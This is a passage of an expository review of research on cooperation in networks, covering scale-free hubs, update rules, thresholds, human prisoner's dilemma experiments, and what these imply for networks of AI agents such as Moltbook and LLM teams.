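| Below 0.24 | More cooperation than with equal degrees |
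| 0.3 | More cooperation only for T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | More cooperation only for T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | No advantage left |
| 2 or more | Agents with few links keep their initial strategies for a very long time |

A charge of h can also erase the hub's lead in the worked example. The cooperating hub then earns 10c − 20h and the defector earns 3c − 2h, so the hub loses its lead once h exceeds about 0.39c, well below what a cooperator pays to help one partner.

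Masuda also counted how often agents changed strategy, which shows who was copying whom. When the charge per link was low, agents with few links switched most often, because they were copying the hubs. When the charge was moderate, hubs switched most often. At charges of 2 or more, agents with few links lost the least, and hubs copied them whether they cooperated or defected. About half of the population was still cooperating after 5,000 rounds, but this was only left over from the starting mixture. Some agents kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds, and Masuda expected the share of cooperators to fall eventually.

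Masuda found similar patterns in the donation game and, less strongly, in the snowdrift game. The scale-free advantage therefore also holds in a game where defectors impose a loss on cooperators, provided that each link reduces a player's payoff only slightly. In some relationships, such as political conflicts or environmental problems, the parties cannot avoid dealing with each other, and even the best outcome may be a loss. More links then mean more losses, so hubs make poor models for others to follow.

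### Who copies whom

The argument also requires hubs to influence their neighbours more than their neighbours influence them. Whether they do depends on the update rule, even when payoffs play no part. For a star with one hub and 20 other agents, results from Allen and colleagues give the chance that a new strategy spreads from a single agent to all the others without payoffs affecting the outcome.

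| Where the strategy starts | Death-birth rule | Birth-death rule |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub | 50% | 0.25% |
| At one of the other agents | 2.5% | 5% |

Under the death-birth rule, the 20 outer agents can copy only the hub, so its strategy spreads easily. Under the birth-death rule, the outer agents can replace only the hub, which changes its strategy so often that it has little lasting influence.

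Despite the hub's influence, selection does not favour cooperation on a star under the death-birth rule, however large the benefit. When the hub's place falls vacant, the outer agents compete for it. They have all received the same help from the hub, but the cooperators' payoffs are lower by c, so defectors have the advantage. When an outer agent's place falls vacant, the hub fills it without competition, so payoffs have no effect. The result is the same whether payoffs are totalled or averaged over links, because each outer agent has only one link.

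The threshold of 3 for a large star is thus specific to pairwise comparison of totals. McAvoy and colleagues found a similar difference between update rules on "rich club" networks, where agents in a core are linked to everyone and the remaining agents are linked only to the core. With six agents in the core, a very large periphery, and cooperators who give up c to provide b on every link, the critical ratio of b to c is 23 under pairwise comparison, but under the death-birth rule no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation.

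Wu and colleagues tried two other update rules, both using average payoffs. When agents copied the neighbour with the highest average, cooperation fell quickly as T rose and stayed low over a wide range. When agents could also occasionally copy a neighbour that had done worse than themselves, cooperation died out completely above a certain value of T, which was lower the more often such mistakes occurred. Experiments on fixed networks have since examined whether people copy the contacts with the highest payoffs at all.

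### Links between hubs

Preferential attachment tends to connect hubs to one another, because the oldest agents have the most links and joined the network at about the same time. The original simulations therefore combined two features, unequal numbers of links and links between hubs. To separate them, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts compared these networks with random ones that had the same degree distribution.

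Random wiring still gave more cooperation than a well-mixed population, but less than preferential attachment. In the snowdrift game, defectors disappeared over the entire range on networks grown by preferential attachment. In the stag hunt, cooperators eliminated defectors where the two had coexisted on the random networks. Santos and colleagues attribute the difference to clusters of cooperators among the hubs. Long-range links make it hard for compact clusters to form in the population at large, but connected hubs can form one.

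In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) looked at where cooperators were in the network. They started with 4,000-agent networks grown by preferential attachment and rewired them at random, keeping each agent's degree the same. After the share of cooperators had settled, they followed the agents for another 10,000 rounds and identified those that cooperated throughout.

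Earlier work had found that on networks grown by preferential attachment, these permanent cooperators formed a single cluster held together by hubs. After rewiring, they were fewer and sometimes split into several clusters. For T between 1.2 and 1.9, agents that kept switching between cooperation and defection supplied most of the cooperation. Poncela and colleagues argue that separate clusters are weaker because their members have fewer cooperators nearby to help them and more defectors at their borders. Cooperation fragmented on a network that still had its hubs, and this did not require the network itself to break up. The overall share of cooperators was lower than before rewiring, though still higher than on random networks without pronounced hubs.

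Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, found that more links between hubs do not always help cooperation. They started from networks of 1,024 agents and repeatedly swapped the ends of two links, which changes who is connected to whom without changing anyone's degree. They then measured hub-to-hub linking by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, adding up the results, and dividing by the largest sum possible for the same degrees, which gives a score of at most 1.

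Cooperation was highest at scores between 0.35 and 0.45 for all values of T. At high scores, most hubs defected. Two networks with the same list of degrees can have very different levels of cooperation, so knowing that a network is scale-free is not enough to predict how much its agents will cooperate.

The three teams' findings are compatible if cooperation benefits from some links between hubs but suffers from too many. Too many links may harm cooperation because hubs with similar incomes are slow to copy one another. A defecting hub can then keep exploiting cooperating hubs for a long time, whereas small neighbours would have copied it and stopped providing income. Nath and colleagues did not establish this mechanism, but their results rule out the simple view that hubs in a scale-free network will end up cooperating.

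### Thresholds for 1.3 million networks

The simulations described so far cover a limited number of networks and mostly strong responses to payoffs. Allen and colleagues' survey is much broader, covering 1.3 million random networks generated in ten ways, including preferential attachment. Of these networks, 71% could support cooperation, always with a threshold higher than the network's average degree.

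Unequal degrees thus did not lower the threshold below what the b/c > k rule would suggest for a network with the same average degree. An approximation proposed earlier by other researchers puts the threshold near the average degree of an agent's neighbours. This is usually higher than agents' own average degree, because hubs are neighbours of so many others. To the extent that this holds, unequal degrees make cooperation harder. Allen and colleagues found the approximation reasonable for many networks, but thresholds varied widely around it.

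The survey shows that unequal degrees do not in general produce the advantage of scale-free networks. This does not refute Santos and Pacheco, because the survey assumes average payoffs, death-birth updating and weak selection, while their simulations used total payoffs, a different update rule and strong selection.

Carefully built networks can have lower thresholds than the random ones. Joining two large stars with a link between their hubs gives a threshold of 2.5, although neither star could support cooperation alone, so one link between hubs can matter more than the degrees of all the agents. With ten large stars and links between all the hubs, the threshold is about 1.6, and with many stars it approaches 1.5. The average degree in that last case is 2, so the threshold is lower than the average degree even with average payoffs.

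### Which payoffs fit AI agents

None of these studies models AI agents, so we can only infer how their assumptions apply to an agent that serves many partners at once. We would need to know how costs and benefits grow with the number of partners, and what people or programs compare when they choose between strategies.

McAvoy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cooperation by how costs and benefits depend on the number of partners. In the first, a cooperator incurs a cost for each partner and gives each one a full benefit, as when an AI agent checks each client's code separately. In the second, it incurs a single cost for something that all its partners can use in full, such as open-source software, a published finding, or a tool that an AI agent publishes for all its clients. In the third, it incurs a single cost for a fixed benefit that its partners have to share, as when an AI agent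 divides a fixed computing budget among its clients.

The table applies this classification to a star with one hub and 20 partners, all cooperating, with b = 3c.

| Type of help | Hub's total payoff | Each partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A cost and a full benefit for every partner | 40c | 2c |
| One cost, and a full benefit for every partner | 59c | 2c |
| One cost, and one benefit split among partners | 59c | −0.85c |

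In the last row, each partner gives its whole benefit to the hub and receives a twentieth of the hub's benefit in return. The partners would be better off if nobody cooperated. McAvoy and colleagues found that selection can favour this type of cooperation even when it lowers the population's total payoff. On rich club networks with pairwise comparison, the critical ratio approaches zero as the periphery grows. The spread of cooperation through hubs is therefore weak evidence that most agents have gained from it.

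Comparing total payoffs is the natural assumption if operators copy the agents with the highest profits or the most users, while comparing averages is more natural if they choose agents by success rate, customer rating or cost per task. Operators would copy a hub that earns 10c over 20 links if they looked at its total, but it would rank poorly on its average of 0.5c per link. The same agents on the same network could therefore move towards cooperation or away from it, depending on which figure their operators use to rank them.

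Software can serve many partners in parallel, so time may limit a software hub less than a human one. But each connection may still require computing, monitoring and security checks, and those costs correspond to Masuda's charge per link. If they are high relative to the value of a typical exchange, hubs lose their advantage even when operators compare total profits.

Hammond and colleagues expect AI networks to be dense, which could be a further obstacle to cooperation. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts report in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that network structure alone cannot sustain cooperation when agents have unequal numbers of links and the average number is high. In their model, cooperation survives on such networks only if agents can also change their links.

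## Dependence on a few hubs

A network can have very unequal degrees without depending on any one agent. Suppose a network of 210 agents has ten hubs, each linked to the other nine and to 20 agents that have no other links. Each hub has 29 links, and the other 200 agents have one each. If one hub fails, its 20 outer agents lose their only partner, but the remaining 189 agents still have partners. If a single hub is instead linked to all 209 other agents, most agents again have one link, but losing the hub leaves nobody with a partner.

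The second network is a star, the most centralized kind of network. Centralization is the extent to which interaction runs through one or a few nodes. The usual measure, from the sociologist Linton Freeman, is the sum of the gaps between each node's degree and the highest degree in the network, divided by the same sum for a star of equal size. A star scores 1, and a network whose nodes all have the same degree scores 0. In the ten-hub network, each of the 200 outer agents has 28 fewer links than a hub, so the score is 5,600/43,472, or about 0.13.

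In a centralized network, one agent's choice can matter a great deal. Allen and colleagues show that under the death-birth rule, when payoffs have no effect, the chance that one agent's strategy takes over the population equals that agent's share of all link-ends (each link has two). A hub in the ten-hub network has 29 of 490 link-ends, so its chance is about 6%. The hub of a star has half of all link-ends, so its chance is 50% however many outer agents there are.

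### Why selection cannot favour cooperation on a star

The coalescence times also explain why, under the death-birth rule, selection never favours cooperation on a star, however large the benefit. Selection favours cooperation when b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, where tₙ is the average coalescence time for the two ends of an n-step walk.

On a star, every step runs between the hub and an outer agent, so any walk with an odd number of steps has the hub at one end and an outer agent at the other. One-step and three-step walks therefore connect the same kind of pair, which makes t₃ equal to t₁ and removes b from the condition.

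With 20 outer agents, t₁ and t₃ are both 2.81 and t₂ is 1.81, so the condition becomes 0 > 1.81c, which is never true. A cooperator and its rival two steps away receive help for equally long, so a larger benefit helps both equally, but the cooperator bears the cost for longer.

Stronger links do not change this, because the walks still alternate between the hub and the outer agents. Adding hubs may not help either. Allen and colleagues get the same result when every agent in one group is linked to every agent in the other but to no one in its own, as in a market where buyers deal with every seller but never with each other.

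### The argument that hubs make cooperation brittle

Where hubs do support cooperation, as they can under other update rules, that cooperation may be easy to destroy. The argument is that AI agents that choose their own contacts come to link mostly to the same few agents, which then largely determine how much everyone cooperates. If one of those few fails or starts to defect, cooperation would fall far beyond the agents directly linked to it. The evidence for these steps comes from different systems and is much stronger for some steps than for others.

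### Hubs on Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are meant only to watch. Several papers analyse its public data from the first two weeks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses a snapshot from 2 February. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the forum until 8 February. *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2026) continues to 10 February and compares Moltbook with a week of Reddit.

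| Study | Accounts in the network | What makes a link from A to B | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 5,981 | A replies to a post or comment by B | Gini coefficient of activity: 0.84 |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 | The same | The top 10% of accounts receive nearly half of incoming interactions |
| Price and colleagues | 14,067 | A comments directly on a post by B | Gini coefficient of upvotes: 0.99 |
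| Zhu and colleagues | 39,557 | A replies to a post or comment by B | Centralization of outgoing links: 0.44 |

According to Price and colleagues, the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one party has everything, was 0.99 for upvotes but only 0.60 for how much accounts posted. Without the top 16 accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.84, which is very high.

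The distribution of links across accounts was also heavy-tailed. In Zhu and colleagues' data, accounts with twice as many outgoing links were about 3.6 times rarer on Moltbook and eight times rarer on Reddit. Outgoing links were much more centralized on Moltbook, with a centralization score of 0.4441 compared with 0.0027 on Reddit.

That last gap is less dramatic than it looks. In a large network with few links per node, Freeman's measure is close to the share of all other accounts that the most active one has replied to. Moltbook's score implies about 17,600 of 39,557 accounts, and Reddit's implies about 21,000 of 7.9 million. The busiest Reddit user therefore replied to more accounts, and one very active account on a small, new forum is enough to produce Moltbook's high score.

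It also matters whether a hub sends many messages or attracts them. Price and colleagues ranked accounts both ways, and no account made both top-20 lists. The most active commenter commented on posts by 3,473 others, a quarter of the network. The account with the most incoming links received comments from 423 others, or 3%. That figure may be too low, because the researchers could collect at most 100 comments per post. Still, the scale-free argument requires hubs that others copy, and an account that comments on thousands of posts may have no influence on their authors.

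Only 19.7% of links ran both ways in Holtz's network and 13.6% in that of Zhu and colleagues, compared with 31% on Reddit. Price and colleagues found only about 1%, partly because they count a link as returned only when two agents comment on each other's posts. If A answers B's comment under A's own post, that does not count.

The first 25% of posting accounts to join averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the last 25% averaged 1.9. Preferential attachment would produce this pattern, but Price and colleagues point out that early accounts also had more days to collect votes and less competition at the start.

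None of these networks records cooperation. A comment takes an agent very little effort and may not help the recipient. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, some of them advertising cryptocurrency. Researchers could not verify which accounts agents ran, and people had written the agents' prompts and objectives. Moltbook is good evidence that activity and attention can become concentrated within days on a forum for agents, but it doesn't show whether the agents at the centre help anyone, or whether others would follow them if they did.

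### Preferential attachment among LLM agents

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied how links form under controlled conditions. Their LLM agents worked together on questions or debated answers while the network grew over 100 steps. Each network started with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The two types differed in their underlying model or in the role their prompts assigned.

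At each step, a program chose candidate pairs, often including a newly added agent. One agent in each pair wrote a message to persuade the other to connect. The other then decided how much communication to allow (text length, further rounds and reasoning effort). Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence as the communication it sent divided by the communication it received.

Stronger models generally became more influential than weaker ones from the same family, but an agent's role could matter more than its ability. Agents assigned to explain became more influential than those assigned to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. In debates, agents arguing for a claim gained a similar advantage over those arguing against it.

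Part of the preferential attachment was built into the experiment. The program was more likely to choose a type that already accounted for much of the communication, so agents encountered that type more often regardless of how they rated it. Within a type, it chose individuals at random, so an agent's past links helped it only by adding to its type's total. The experiment shows how a type of agent can become prominent, but it is weak evidence that LLM agents will turn one individual into a hub.

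### Changing the behaviour of hubs

If hubs largely determine how much a network cooperates, changing a few of them should change the behaviour of the whole network. Qiu (2025) tested this in *NetworkGames* with 50 agents built on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and connected by 96 links in a network grown by preferential attachment. In each of 20 rounds, every agent chose separately whether to cooperate with each neighbour in a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who both cooperated got 3 points each, and two who both defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

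Each agent's prompt described one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In one condition, all types were assigned at random. In the other two, Qiu gave the five best-connected agents the same type. The prompt for the sociable "Consul" included the words "Value harmony and cooperation", while the "Commander" was told to pursue success and efficiency. The cooperation rate was 67.5% with Consuls as hubs, 28.0% with Commanders as hubs, and 43.8% with random assignment. The headline change from 28% to 67% therefore compares the two interventions with each other, not with random assignment.

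The direction of the effect was the same in every setting that Qiu tried, but its size varied.

| Network | Random types | Consul hubs | Commander hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

In the third run, cooperative hubs raised cooperation by less than six percentage points. Commander hubs reduced cooperation least in the largest network, where some groups of cooperators survived far from the hubs.

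These figures may have little to do with cooperation spreading. Qiu measures the share of links on which both agents cooperate, and the hubs' own links count toward that share. In a network grown this way, the five best-connected of 50 agents typically take part in 40% to 50% of all links. If all of those links became mutually cooperative and the other links stayed at 43.8%, the overall rate would rise to between 66% and 72%. If cooperation disappeared from the hubs' links alone, the rate would fall to between 22% and 26%. Both results are close to what Qiu found, so Qiu would need to report links between the other agents separately to show that hubs changed how those agents treat one another.

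Some evidence suggests that hubs influence cooperation indirectly. Before each choice, the agents saw what share of their neighbours had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this information, cooperation on the scale-free network fell from 42.0% to 23.4%. An agent with two neighbours, one of them a hub, could therefore become more cooperative towards both because the hub had cooperated. This mechanism is conformity, which differs from the one in the scale-free argument because these agents never saw what their neighbours earned.

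When types were assigned at random, the scale-free network had less cooperation than a network where every agent had four links (42.0% against 47.8%), and two further runs gave the same order. Qiu attributes the advantage of equal degrees to clustering, but the equal-degree network had a clustering coefficient of only 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a small-world network that had slightly less cooperation. With another small model, Gemma 3 4B, the scale-free network had the most cooperation (18.2% against 14.3%). Qiu reports the test with changed hubs only for Llama, so we don't know what the result would be with the much more capable models that now run most agents.

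### Losing a hub

In *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, Perc (2009) simulated how removing agents from a network affects cooperation. The networks had 5,000 agents with an average of four links each and grew by preferential attachment. Agents compared total payoffs and copied neighbours who had earned more, as in the original scale-free simulations. Perc removed agents either at random or by repeatedly choosing the one with the most links.

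Removing up to 6% of agents at random had no visible effect on cooperation. A 6% loss removes, on average, only nine of the 150 best-connected agents, so most hubs survive. Removing hubs deliberately did far more damage. When the temptation to defect was at its highest, with a defector earning twice as much from a cooperator as another cooperator would, removing the best-connected 3% led defectors to replace 87% of the cooperators.

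Losing hubs did much less damage when temptation was low, as long as only a few were missing. In the snowdrift game, where shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, losing hubs had almost no effect when the cost of cooperating was low relative to its benefit. Cooperation rose slightly at intermediate cost-to-benefit ratios and fell sharply only near the top of the range.

Perc attributes the collapse to degrees becoming much more equal once the hubs are gone. The network also breaks into separate parts when targeted removal reaches about 2.8%, close to the point where cooperation is lowest under high temptation. Because both changes happen together, the simulations cannot show how much each contributes.

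The results also don't show what happens when an established cooperative network loses a hub. The hubs were already missing when play began, and half of the remaining agents started as defectors. Cooperation therefore had trouble establishing itself without the former hubs, but cooperators who had already formed stable groups might do better.

Perc's networks were also much less centralized than a star. By the usual growth formula, the largest hub would be linked to about 140 agents, or 3% of the population, and the collapse required removing up to 150 agents. In a star, losing one agent, the hub, ends all interaction.

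A hub that stays in place but starts to defect can spread defection to its neighbors. Suppose a star has 20 outer agents, all cooperating, and b = 3c. If the hub disappears, the outer agents earn nothing but remain cooperators, so they can still help any new partners they find. If the hub defects instead, it earns 60c in a round while each outer agent loses c. Under the rule in the scale-free simulations, an outer agent that compares itself with the hub then switches to defection with a probability of about 76%. The hub soon has little cooperation left to exploit, but by then the outer agents have become defectors too.

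### Faulty agents in LLM teams

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared how far errors spread through star-shaped teams of LLM agents when they started with the manager, at the hub, or with a worker. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, an error from the hub reached the whole system, while one from a worker reached 9.7% of it. In a second framework, CrewAI, errors from the hub spread 6.29 times as far as those from workers.

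A hub can also contain other agents' errors, because in these star networks a worker's error reaches the other workers only if the hub adopts it. In a LangGraph team with one manager and nine workers, all equally likely to make an error, the average reach at these rates would be about 19%. Centralization makes the damage depend heavily on where an error starts, and errors in most positions do fairly little damage.

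Zhang and Krishnamurthy found a similar pattern in the networks their agents formed. They froze each network and followed information through five rounds of communication. Both false claims and correct evidence reached more of the network when they came from central agents than when they came from agents at the edge. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) also warns that useful contributions are lost and errors grow when weaker agents gain disproportionate influence.

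The damage a communication fault does depends on when it occurs as well as where. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared faults in flat, sequential and hierarchical teams, using three model configurations. Flat teams coped better overall because they had an additional path for information, but that path helped little if the fault occurred before the necessary evidence had reached it. When the fault was in the initial request, success rates differed by no more than 0.5% across team types.

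A hub can also cause trouble gradually. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) linked the structure of LLM teams to the kinds of failure that occurred in them. Centralized teams characteristically had problems with checking, as the hub's standard for judging work drifted out of line with what its workers were doing.

In a rough counterpart to Perc's random removals, *ResMAS* (2026) found that LLM teams withstood random agent failures better when they had more agents and more communication links. But adding links could make cooperation harder if the agents had competing interests, because under the death-birth rule each extra link per agent raises the benefit needed for cooperation to spread.

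The agents in these teams mostly worked towards a shared goal. An agent that passes on a mistake is not defecting and usually gains nothing from the mistake. The experiments are therefore good evidence that central agents widely influence what a team believes or produces, but they don't show whether a defecting hub would make other agents defect. That depends on what those agents copy and what they stand to gain.

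### Restoring cooperation at the hub

A hub's influence makes it dangerous, but also makes it an efficient place to intervene. Qiu argues that online platforms could focus on a small number of well-connected accounts instead of policing millions of interactions. In the main experiment, changing the prompts of five agents raised the cooperation rate from 28.0% to 67.5%. Those figures come from separate runs that each started afresh, so the experiment did not test whether the change could restore cooperation after it had collapsed.

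The experiment also kept the hubs' personalities fixed. Restoring cooperation is harder if hubs respond to their own losses. In the star with 20 outer agents and b = 3c, suppose that everyone defects and an operator switches the hub to cooperation. The hub loses 20c in a round, while each outer agent gains 3c. No outer agent will copy the hub, and the hub has about a 29% chance of copying an outer agent each time it compares itself with one.

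An operator could prevent that by making the hub cooperate and covering its losses. Even then, a defecting outer agent would start to copy the hub only once the hub earned more than 3c, which requires eight of the 20 outer agents to be cooperating already. Repairing the star under this rule therefore takes the hub and eight others, although one agent is enough to corrupt it. Agents that follow the majority of their neighbours, as Qiu's seem to do in part, might be easier to return to cooperation because the hub's poor earnings would not deter them.

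An operator can also reduce the influence of central agents, but this helps only if those agents are less reliable than the others. Zhang and Krishnamurthy weakened the links through which the more influential type of agent reached the other type. Answers improved modestly when the influential type was less reliable and got worse when it was more reliable. The operator therefore needs to know which agents are more reliable before weakening any links.

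Allen and colleagues calculated that linking each outer agent of a star to one other outer agent avoids this problem. Odd-length walks then no longer all have the hub at one end, so t₃ can exceed t₁ and cooperation becomes possible under the death-birth rule. With 20 outer agents, ten such links lower the threshold from infinity to about 10.3, and the threshold approaches 8 as the number of agents grows.

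If the outer agents instead form a ring around the hub, the threshold is about 11.1 with 20 of them and 7.7 with very many. The ring also keeps the outer agents connected if the hub fails. With 20 outer agents, each then has two neighbours and the threshold falls to 2.25, so losing the hub makes cooperation easier on this network under the death-birth rule.

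## Do people and language models respond to a fixed network?

Most of the thresholds and simulations so far assume that agents compare payoffs and copy neighbours who have earned more. If people or AI agents choose differently, a network predicted to favour cooperation may have no effect on it. Experimenters can test this assumption by having people play a repeated game on a fixed network, paying them according to their results and recording every choice.

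### 1,229 students on two networks

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) describes the largest test of this kind up to then, held in Spain in December 2011. In it, 1,229 students from 42 secondary schools played online at the same time. The researchers placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice that wrapped around at the edges, so everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where most students had two or three neighbours and a few had as many as 16.

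In each round, a student picked one of two colours, and the choice applied to all neighbours. One colour stood for cooperation and the other for defection, though the instructions used neither word. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing. These payoffs make the game a weak prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Nowak and May's model. After each round, students saw what every neighbour had chosen and earned. A program chose for anyone who took longer than 20 seconds, but students made about 90% of the choices themselves.

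Cooperation was almost the same on both networks. About 60% of students cooperated at first, but the share soon fell to around 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. Theorists had expected much more cooperation on the heterogeneous network because of the scale-free argument.

After 51 rounds, the same students played a 59-round control phase in which the organisers gave everyone new neighbours before each round. Cooperation was low from the start of this phase. However, the students had just watched cooperation decline in the earlier rounds, so the reshuffling may not be the reason.

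The comparison between the two networks avoids that problem, but it tests only one version of the scale-free argument. The screen adjusted each neighbour's earnings to the viewer's own number of links. If a neighbour with two links had earned 10 points, a student with five links saw 25. A student who copied the highest figure would therefore have copied the neighbour with the highest average per link, not the hub with the highest total. Wu and colleagues' simulations had already shown that the scale-free advantage disappears when agents compare averages.

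### Moody conditional cooperation

A student's own last choice, together with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, helped to predict what the student would do next. Differences in earnings between neighbours did not, and students did not copy their highest-earning neighbour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. It is conditional because people who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many neighbours cooperated too. It is moody because people who have just defected do not respond in this way, and may even cooperate less when their neighbours cooperate more.

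Gracia-Lázaro (2012) gives straight-line fits for these responses in its supporting material. The table shows the chance of cooperating that these fits imply at the two extremes.

| Student's last choice | Neighbours who cooperated | Lattice | Heterogeneous network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | None | 46% | 48% |
| Cooperate | All | 58% | 60% |
| Defect | None | 35% | 31% |
| Defect | All | 20% | 28% |

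These responses are enough to work out where cooperation should settle. Suppose a share x of the students on the lattice cooperate, and that cooperators and defectors have equally cooperative neighbours. The share in the next round is then

x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x).

The first term covers students who have just cooperated, and the second covers those who have just defected. The share stops changing at x = 0.37, and the same calculation for the heterogeneous network gives 0.39. The formula does not include the payoffs or the number of neighbours.

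Clustering hardly changes the result. Suppose cooperators' neighbours cooperate 20 percentage points more often than defectors' neighbours do. In a donation game, cooperators would then out-earn defectors whenever b is more than 5c. Under the students' rule, the same difference raises the stable share of cooperators on the lattice only from 37% to just under 39%. Clusters help in the standard models because they increase cooperators' payoffs, which leads other agents to copy them. This copying doesn't happen if people don't act on payoffs.

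Some of the same researchers had predicted this outcome from an earlier experiment. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents. Some mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and the rest were moody conditional cooperators. Lattices, random networks, scale-free networks and well-mixed populations all reached the same level of cooperation, which depended only on the mix of types, although the network strongly affected how earnings were distributed among the agents. The moody agents responded to their neighbours much more strongly than the Spanish students later did. After cooperating, a moody agent cooperated again with a probability of 38% if no neighbour had cooperated and 100% if all had.

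Moody conditional cooperation describes what the students did but not why. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the same experiment with a model in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do.

### Do people copy success at all?

Ordinary defection is easy to mistake for copying. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, an earlier experiment with 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice, more than 70% of choices matched that of the best-paid neighbour. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* found a match of about 75%, but explained that this is weak evidence of copying because the best-paid choice in a neighbourhood is almost always defection. If people defect 70% of the time for any reason, about 70% of their choices will look like imitation.

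The researchers also simulated the 13 × 13 experiment, keeping the lattice and payoffs but using agents that copied the best earner. Depending on the starting positions, cooperation either died out or took over almost completely, and it never settled at the intermediate level seen among the students. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* examined three lattice experiments and found no significant evidence that people copied the best earner or compared themselves with one neighbour at a time. All three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation.

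Those studies looked for copying in data collected for other purposes. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports an experiment designed to detect it. Nine groups of 16 people played on a 4 × 4 lattice for 50 rounds. In five groups, players saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while in the other four they saw only the choices. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 and mutual defection paid 1. When one player defected against a cooperator, the defector received 6 and the cooperator received nothing.

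Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% in both conditions within roughly ten rounds. People who could see their neighbours' earnings tended to switch to the choice of a better-paid neighbour, especially when the gap in earnings was large. This did not help cooperation, because defectors earned more than cooperators. In a statistical model that controlled for round, showing people their neighbours' earnings reduced the odds of cooperation by about 28%. The model treats every decision as independent, but the 16 people on each lattice influenced each other, so the nine groups give weaker evidence than the very small p-values suggest.

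The assumption that people copy success is therefore partly true. People copy to some extent when they can see who is doing well, but their own last choice and their neighbours' choices also influence what they do. Copying helps cooperation only where cooperators already earn more than defectors.

### Fixed networks that sustained cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had failed to show that fixed networks support cooperation because their payoffs did not meet the theoretical condition. That condition requires the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating, b/c, to exceed the number of neighbours, k.

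They arranged people in a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave every neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. As in the Spanish experiment, players made a single choice for all their neighbours and then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned.

In the first experiment, 109 people from Yale's subject pool played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. Cooperation stayed high when players kept fixed positions and declined when positions changed every round. Unlike the Spanish students, each person took part in only one of the two conditions.

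For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of about 24 played 15 rounds under all nine combinations of two, four or six neighbours (k) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6, with four groups per combination. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k and kept falling in the other six. It also fell when the researchers reshuffled the players, even with b/c above k.

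The researchers also observed the clustering that cooperation requires in theory. Where b/c exceeded k, cooperators soon had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. In the other six combinations, no such clusters formed, and defectors earned more.

A high ratio of benefit to cost might encourage cooperation on any network. Rand and colleagues allowed for this and still found more cooperation in the final round where b/c exceeded k, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.047). The experiment had three combinations above the threshold, so it is good evidence that more benefit and fewer neighbours help, but weaker evidence that the change comes exactly where b/c equals k.

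The result also doesn't show that people were copying success. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to avoid a loss. A cooperator with four neighbours gives up 40 points, and one cooperating neighbour returns 60 if the ratio is 6 and exactly 40 if it is 4. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore produce the same threshold without looking at anyone else's earnings.

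Reciprocity could also contribute, since people with fixed neighbours can reward cooperators and punish defectors. Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours were just as fixed in the six combinations where cooperation declined. But punishment is also easier to target when there are few neighbours. A player who defects to punish one of two neighbours hurts one innocent person, while a player with six neighbours may hurt five.

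### Why the experiments disagree

The payoffs in Spain did not form a donation game, so Rand and colleagues compare experiments using a general ratio, Q*. If mutual cooperation pays R, mutual defection P, defecting against a cooperator T and cooperating with a defector S, then

Q* = (R + T − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

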